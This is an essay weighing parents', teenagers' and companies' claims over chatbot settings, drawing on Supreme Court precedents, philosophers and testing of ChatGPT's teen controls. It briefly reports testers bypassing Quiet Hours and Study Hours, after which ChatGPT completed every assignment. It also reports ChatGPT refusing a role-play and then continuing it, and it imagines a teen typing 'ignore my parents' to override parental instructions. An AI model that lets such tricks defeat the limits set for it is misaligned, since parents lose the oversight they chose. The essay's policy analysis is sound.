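The two sides differ more over what should happen when parents do nothing. Ambrose thinks parents should be able to set time limits but opposes limits set by law. A fourteen-year-old whose parents never open the settings could then use a chatbot all day, whereas Adam's Law would stop him after two hours.

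## Arguments over how much say parents should have

Adam's Law and ChatGPT's settings give parents some say over teenagers' time on chatbots and the functions they can use, but companies still decide the chatbots' outlook. Critics disagree about what should replace this arrangement. Some want parents to have more authority, some want to protect teenagers from their parents as well as from companies, and others think companies should do much of the work that the controls now leave to families.

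### Parents' authority over what their children learn

Parents who want a say over a chatbot's outlook can cite three decisions of the US Supreme Court. In 1922 Oregon's voters passed a law that required most children aged 8 to 16 to attend public school. Two operators of private schools, a Catholic society and a military academy, sued. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Court blocked the law because it unreasonably interfered with parents' liberty to direct their children's upbringing. It wrote that a child is "not the mere creature of the State". The decision protected parents' right to choose a school but gave them no right to write its lessons, and the state could still inspect private schools and require certain subjects.

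In 1972 the Court went further in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Three Amish parents had refused to send their children to school after eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The Court ruled for the parents because high school would have exposed the children to values that conflicted with their families' faith, and because the Amish had a record of training their teenagers well without it. But the Court noted that parents' power may be limited if their decisions endanger a child's health or safety.

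The most recent case is *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five "LGBTQ+-inclusive" storybooks for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. It first let parents take their children out of lessons that used the books, then withdrew the option. Parents of several faiths sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them 6–3. While the case continued, the board had to tell the parents in advance when it would use the books and let them excuse their children.

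The parents won the right to be notified and to opt out, but not a different lesson. A chatbot setting modelled on that result would notify the Carters, the religiously conservative family described earlier, when their daughter asked about sex, and would let them have the chatbot decline to answer. That would give them more control over content than ChatGPT does now, but the chatbot still wouldn't teach their view of marriage.

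*Mahmoud* is also a weaker precedent for teenagers than for small children. The Court said judges may treat lessons for high-school students differently, and that it matters whether a school presents the material neutrally. It is much harder to object on these grounds to a chatbot that sets out several views for a fifteen-year-old than to a teacher who reads a picture book to six-year-olds and corrects the ones who disagree.

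All three cases limit governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) describes the *Mahmoud* test as applying to government action. OpenAI is a private company, so the Carters couldn't use these rulings to make it change ChatGPT's answers. The Court also rejected the argument that unhappy parents could choose a private school, partly because Maryland makes schooling compulsory, but nobody has to use ChatGPT at home. The cases might apply if a public school required its pupils to use a chatbot, because the school is part of the government.

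The cases therefore support a moral claim more than a legal one. Parents know their child, care for her every day and have to live with the results of how they raise her. OpenAI does none of this, so it seems odd for it to have more say than they do over what she learns about marriage from ChatGPT.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift also defend parents' authority, but with much tighter limits. In their book *Family Values*, they argue that children need close relationships with adults who have authority over them, and that adults benefit from being parents. Such a relationship inevitably passes on some values. A mother who had to hide her beliefs from her son couldn't be spontaneous with him, and they would struggle to be close if they shared no values. But the child's interest in autonomy "severely limits" the parents' right to shape the child's values, according to Crooked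 Timber's summary of the book, *Family Values* (2014).

In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, Swift argues that parents exceed their authority when they deliberately try to influence their children's religious views, even if the children remain able to think for themselves.

On this theory, the Carters' wish looks poorly supported. Mr Carter shares his life with his daughter when he explains over dinner why he thinks sex belongs in marriage, but having a chatbot tell her while he is at work gives him the influence without the closeness that justified it. OpenAI has no better claim, because it has no such relationship with her. The theory also leaves some cases unclear, and in *Family Values Reconsidered* Brighouse and Swift acknowledge "some lack of clarity" in their views on parents' rights to shape values.

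### Teenagers' own claims

Justice William Douglas objected in *Yoder* that his colleagues had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. Frieda Yoder, the only child who had testified, agreed with her parents, so Douglas accepted the ruling for her father. But he wanted the courts to hear from the other two families' children, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, before exempting their parents. He wrote that an Amish boy might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that parents who ended his schooling could permanently close off those careers.

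The majority replied that the children weren't parties to the case and that nobody had shown they disagreed with their parents. The ruling therefore didn't settle what should happen when a teenager and a parent want different things, as they usually do when a family argues about a chatbot.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this worry into a general principle in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". He argued that some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, belong to the adult the child will become, and that others hold them in trust until then. Parents can violate such a right years before the child could use it, by removing the options. Brighouse and Swift see parenthood in a similar way. The review of *Family Values* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes their view of parenthood as a fiduciary relationship, in which parents care for someone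 vulnerable and dependent, much as a trustee must act for a beneficiary.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises the claims of both sides. Article 14 gives children freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and article 16 protects them from arbitrary interference with their privacy. But articles 5 and 14 also require governments to respect parents' guidance, as long as it suits the child's "evolving capacities". By that standard, parents should have more say at 13 than at 17. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. Even if it had, an American teenager couldn't use the convention against OpenAI, because it binds governments.

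ChatGPT doesn't adjust to age in this way. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no meaningful difference in the language, the topics or anything else. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) says that rules for under-18s should reflect the needs and capabilities of different age groups. But the company's rules for linking parents' and teenagers' accounts don't distinguish between younger and older teenagers either, and the parent has the same switches until the teenager turns 18.

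A teenager's own claims matter most when involving a parent would be dangerous. One of the institute's test characters was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. In one message, a tester wrote that Amara's father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing parental alerts in these tests as a failure. But a real girl in Amara's position might well be safer if ChatGPT sent her to a crisis line or a school counsellor than if OpenAI alerted her father.

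The institute recommends that OpenAI either find a way to help teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account or make linking compulsory. Compulsory linking would give Amara's father control of her settings. Helping her without him would suit her better, and ChatGPT already does some of this by encouraging users to involve a trusted adult, who can be an aunt or a teacher. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, it did so in 94% of its answers to the prompts that psychiatrists had marked as needing a crisis resource, up from 87%.

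The dispute over transcripts showed that confidential help matters to teenagers with kind parents too. Even the California counselling rule the Raines cited has exceptions, which suggests that lawmakers there didn't think involving a parent was always best.

These arguments don't rule out parental control, though. Douglas was worried about years of lost schooling, but if the Carters could stop one chatbot from discussing contraception, their daughter could still ask a teacher, a nurse or another chatbot. Her future would be much less open if they controlled every source she had. Feinberg's principle can even support restrictions, because an eating disorder may limit a girl's future far more than a content filter would.

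Parents and teenagers can also decide together. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), the American Psychological Association advises parents to discuss AI with their teenagers and set boundaries with them. OpenAI's linking rules fit that advice fairly well, because neither a parent nor a teenager can turn on the controls alone.

### Whether the controls shift the burden to families

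Other critics think the argument about parents and teenagers places too little responsibility on companies. Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use oversight tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find and use. He would rather companies made the most protective setting the default. For example, a company could give its chatbot a time limit that parents can change, "rather than putting the onus on the parent" to set one.

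Evidence from social media apps gives Golin's complaint some support. Engadget cites a report in which the Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 (59%) either didn't work as described or were difficult to use. This doesn't prove that the companies made them difficult on purpose, and none of the four apps is mainly a chatbot.

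Parental controls take a lot of work, even for a willing parent. A father whose daughter uses ChatGPT and Instagram has to open an account on each, persuade her to accept two invitations, learn two sets of settings and check that they still work. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* warns that a patchwork of protections leaves parents managing different systems while teenagers find the weakest one. The families with the least time for this may include those whose children most need protection. A mother who works nights isn't home to notice what her son is typing late at night, and a teenager whose parents have left may have no adult to link accounts with.

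Parents who set up the controls may still get less control than they expected. The institute found that a teenager could escape Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on the device. Testers could get out of Study Hours by deleting the "@study" at the start of a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI announced alerts about disordered eating on 18 August, but they didn't start until 10 September, so a parent who read the announcement could have relied on them for three weeks before they existed. TechRepublic reported that earlier testing by FOSI, in November 2025, had also found delayed enforcement.

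The controls may also shift blame to parents. In the Raine case, OpenAI cited its rule that minors need a parent's permission, though the institute points out that nobody verifies that permission at signup. Now that parents can link accounts, a company could argue that the family had a safety tool and didn't use it, though a court might not accept that argument.

OpenAI agrees with Golin more than his criticism suggests. Its European blueprint says every AI system should start with strong default protections for teenagers, with parental controls added to them. The company wants AI companies to promote these controls actively and to follow common standards, so that parents don't have to learn a new system for every service. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* adds that no company can keep young people safe online alone.

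That last point is true, but it doesn't settle how much OpenAI should do itself. The company and Golin also disagree about which defaults are protective enough, since ChatGPT has no time limit or quiet hours until somebody sets them. When Engadget asked about disordered eating, OpenAI didn't clarify what, if anything, it would do if a teenager had no linked parent.

The case for making companies responsible for protecting teenagers is most convincing where nearly all parents want the same thing. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help a child plan a suicide, so it makes no sense to ask millions of families to switch that protection on. The case is weaker where parents' values differ, because a company that takes full responsibility for a teenager's welfare also has to decide what is good for her. OpenAI can't tell from a "most protective" setting how parents want ChatGPT to answer a fifteen-year-old's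 question about contraception, since some would consider a refusal protective and others a frank answer.

### Letting families set values within limits

Parents could instead choose some of a chatbot's values, within limits that the developer or the law sets. Ambrose comes close to this position by advising lawmakers not to restrict content themselves and asking platforms to offer parents content filters.

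OpenAI's blueprint says parents need the flexibility to support their teenager "in a way that works best for their family". But the controls it lists cover only linked accounts, memory and chat history, alerts, blocked hours and notices of changed settings.

A setting that let parents specify values would go further than filters or blocked hours. OpenAI's chain of command could treat what they write as a standing instruction, ranked below the Under-18 Principles and above anything the teenager types. Suppose a girl's parents write that when she asks about sex, ChatGPT should explain their church's teaching and suggest that she talk to them. If she asks whether to sleep with her boyfriend, ChatGPT would follow that instruction, even if she typed "ignore my parents". But if she wrote that someone had assaulted her, OpenAI's own rules should come first, and ChatGPT should direct her to help,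 regardless of her parents' instruction.

Some instructions would be much easier to defend than others.

| What the parent asks for | Example | What the teenager could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Include the family's view | "Mention our church's teaching on marriage" | Little, because she still gets the other views |
| Leave out a subject | "Refer questions about contraception to us" | Facts that she needs but won't ask her parents for |
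| Teach one view as true | "Teach that sex belongs in marriage" | A fair account of what other people believe |
| Hide disagreement | "Say that no serious person disagrees" | Any reason to trust the answers |

The main objection is that parents could use such a setting to indoctrinate their children. Even strict parents can't be with their children all the time, but a chatbot could repeat the parents' views at any hour and on any subject, without expressing doubt. The Court worried in *Mahmoud* that a few storybooks would press children to conform to the school's view. A chatbot following parents' instructions could put the same kind of pressure on a teenager to conform to their view, and she might use it every day.

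Supporters can reply that children learn values from the company's default too, even when it is as even-handed as ChatGPT's likely answer about leaving the church. That default reaches many children. In the institute's 2026 survey, 40% of children aged 9 to 17 mentioned ChatGPT, far more than any other consumer chatbot. In *Pierce* the Court denied the state any general power to "standardize its children" through public schools, but one company's default answers could have a similar effect without any law. The Carters might teach their daughter something foolish, but a mistake in OpenAI's default reaches millions of people.

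This reply shows that OpenAI can't claim to be neutral, but it doesn't make every parental instruction as acceptable as the default. An answer that gives both the Catholic and the atheist case may encourage some detachment from faith, but it still shows the girl both arguments, which she wouldn't see if the chatbot hid one. OpenAI could therefore let parents add their own view with little harm to teenagers. Leaving out a subject is harder to justify, especially when a teenager's health is at stake, and no parent should be able to make the chatbot lie.

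Religious schools weaken the objection somewhat. Parents already pay other people to teach their faith for seven hours a day, and *Pierce* protects their right to do so. Anyone who accepts religious schools but rejects a religious setting on a chatbot has to explain the difference. One possible answer is that a pupil at school has teachers who can notice when she is unhappy and friends who disagree with her. Swift can avoid this problem, because his argument also counts against schools that parents choose to pass on their religion.

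A family setting would also have practical problems:

- OpenAI would have to decide which instructions to accept. It might allow a church's teaching on marriage and refuse an instruction to tell a gay son that he is ill. Some parents would call that religious discrimination, and the company would again be judging values.
- The teenager could unlink the account. This would protect her from the worst instructions, but the Carters' setting would last only as long as their daughter put up with it.
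- ChatGPT might not obey. In one of the institute's tests, it said it wouldn't role-play a person threatening to harm herself with a gun, and then continued the scene in the next sentence. If it can't reliably follow OpenAI's own rules, it may not follow a parent's paragraph about marriage either.

Teenagers should at least be able to see what their parents have written, so that they can tell which parts of an answer came from their parents and argue with them about it.

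### Disagreements about facts and about principle

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. OpenAI could give similar families different default settings and compare the results, which would test Golin's claim that defaults protect more children than optional controls. Golin told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried features like the new alerts on a smaller group first, to find out whether the alerts were accurate and whether teenagers ended up better off. Such a trial could also show how many teenagers stop asking about sensitive subjects once they know a parent might get an alert.

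It would also help to know how much a chatbot's answers change teenagers' beliefs. The Carters worry that ChatGPT will draw their daughter away from her faith, and opponents of family settings worry that a chatbot following parents' instructions would keep her in it. Both assume the answers have a large effect. If a year of chatbot answers barely changed anyone's beliefs, both sides would have much less to fear.

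Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a careful study found that family-set instructions made teenagers ten percentage points more likely to keep their parents' religion and had no effect on their health. The Carters would count that as a success, while Swift would probably count it as a harm because the parents had set out to produce it. They would still disagree about whether parents should be allowed to use the setting.

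Some disputes involve both facts and principle. Researchers could estimate how many teenagers have a parent like Amara's father, but people would still have to decide how many families should go without an alert to keep one such girl safe. On age, Douglas cited psychologists who thought that a 14-year-old's moral and intellectual maturity was close to an adult's. Newer research might confirm or correct that, but it couldn't settle how mature a teenager must be before her wishes outweigh her parents'.
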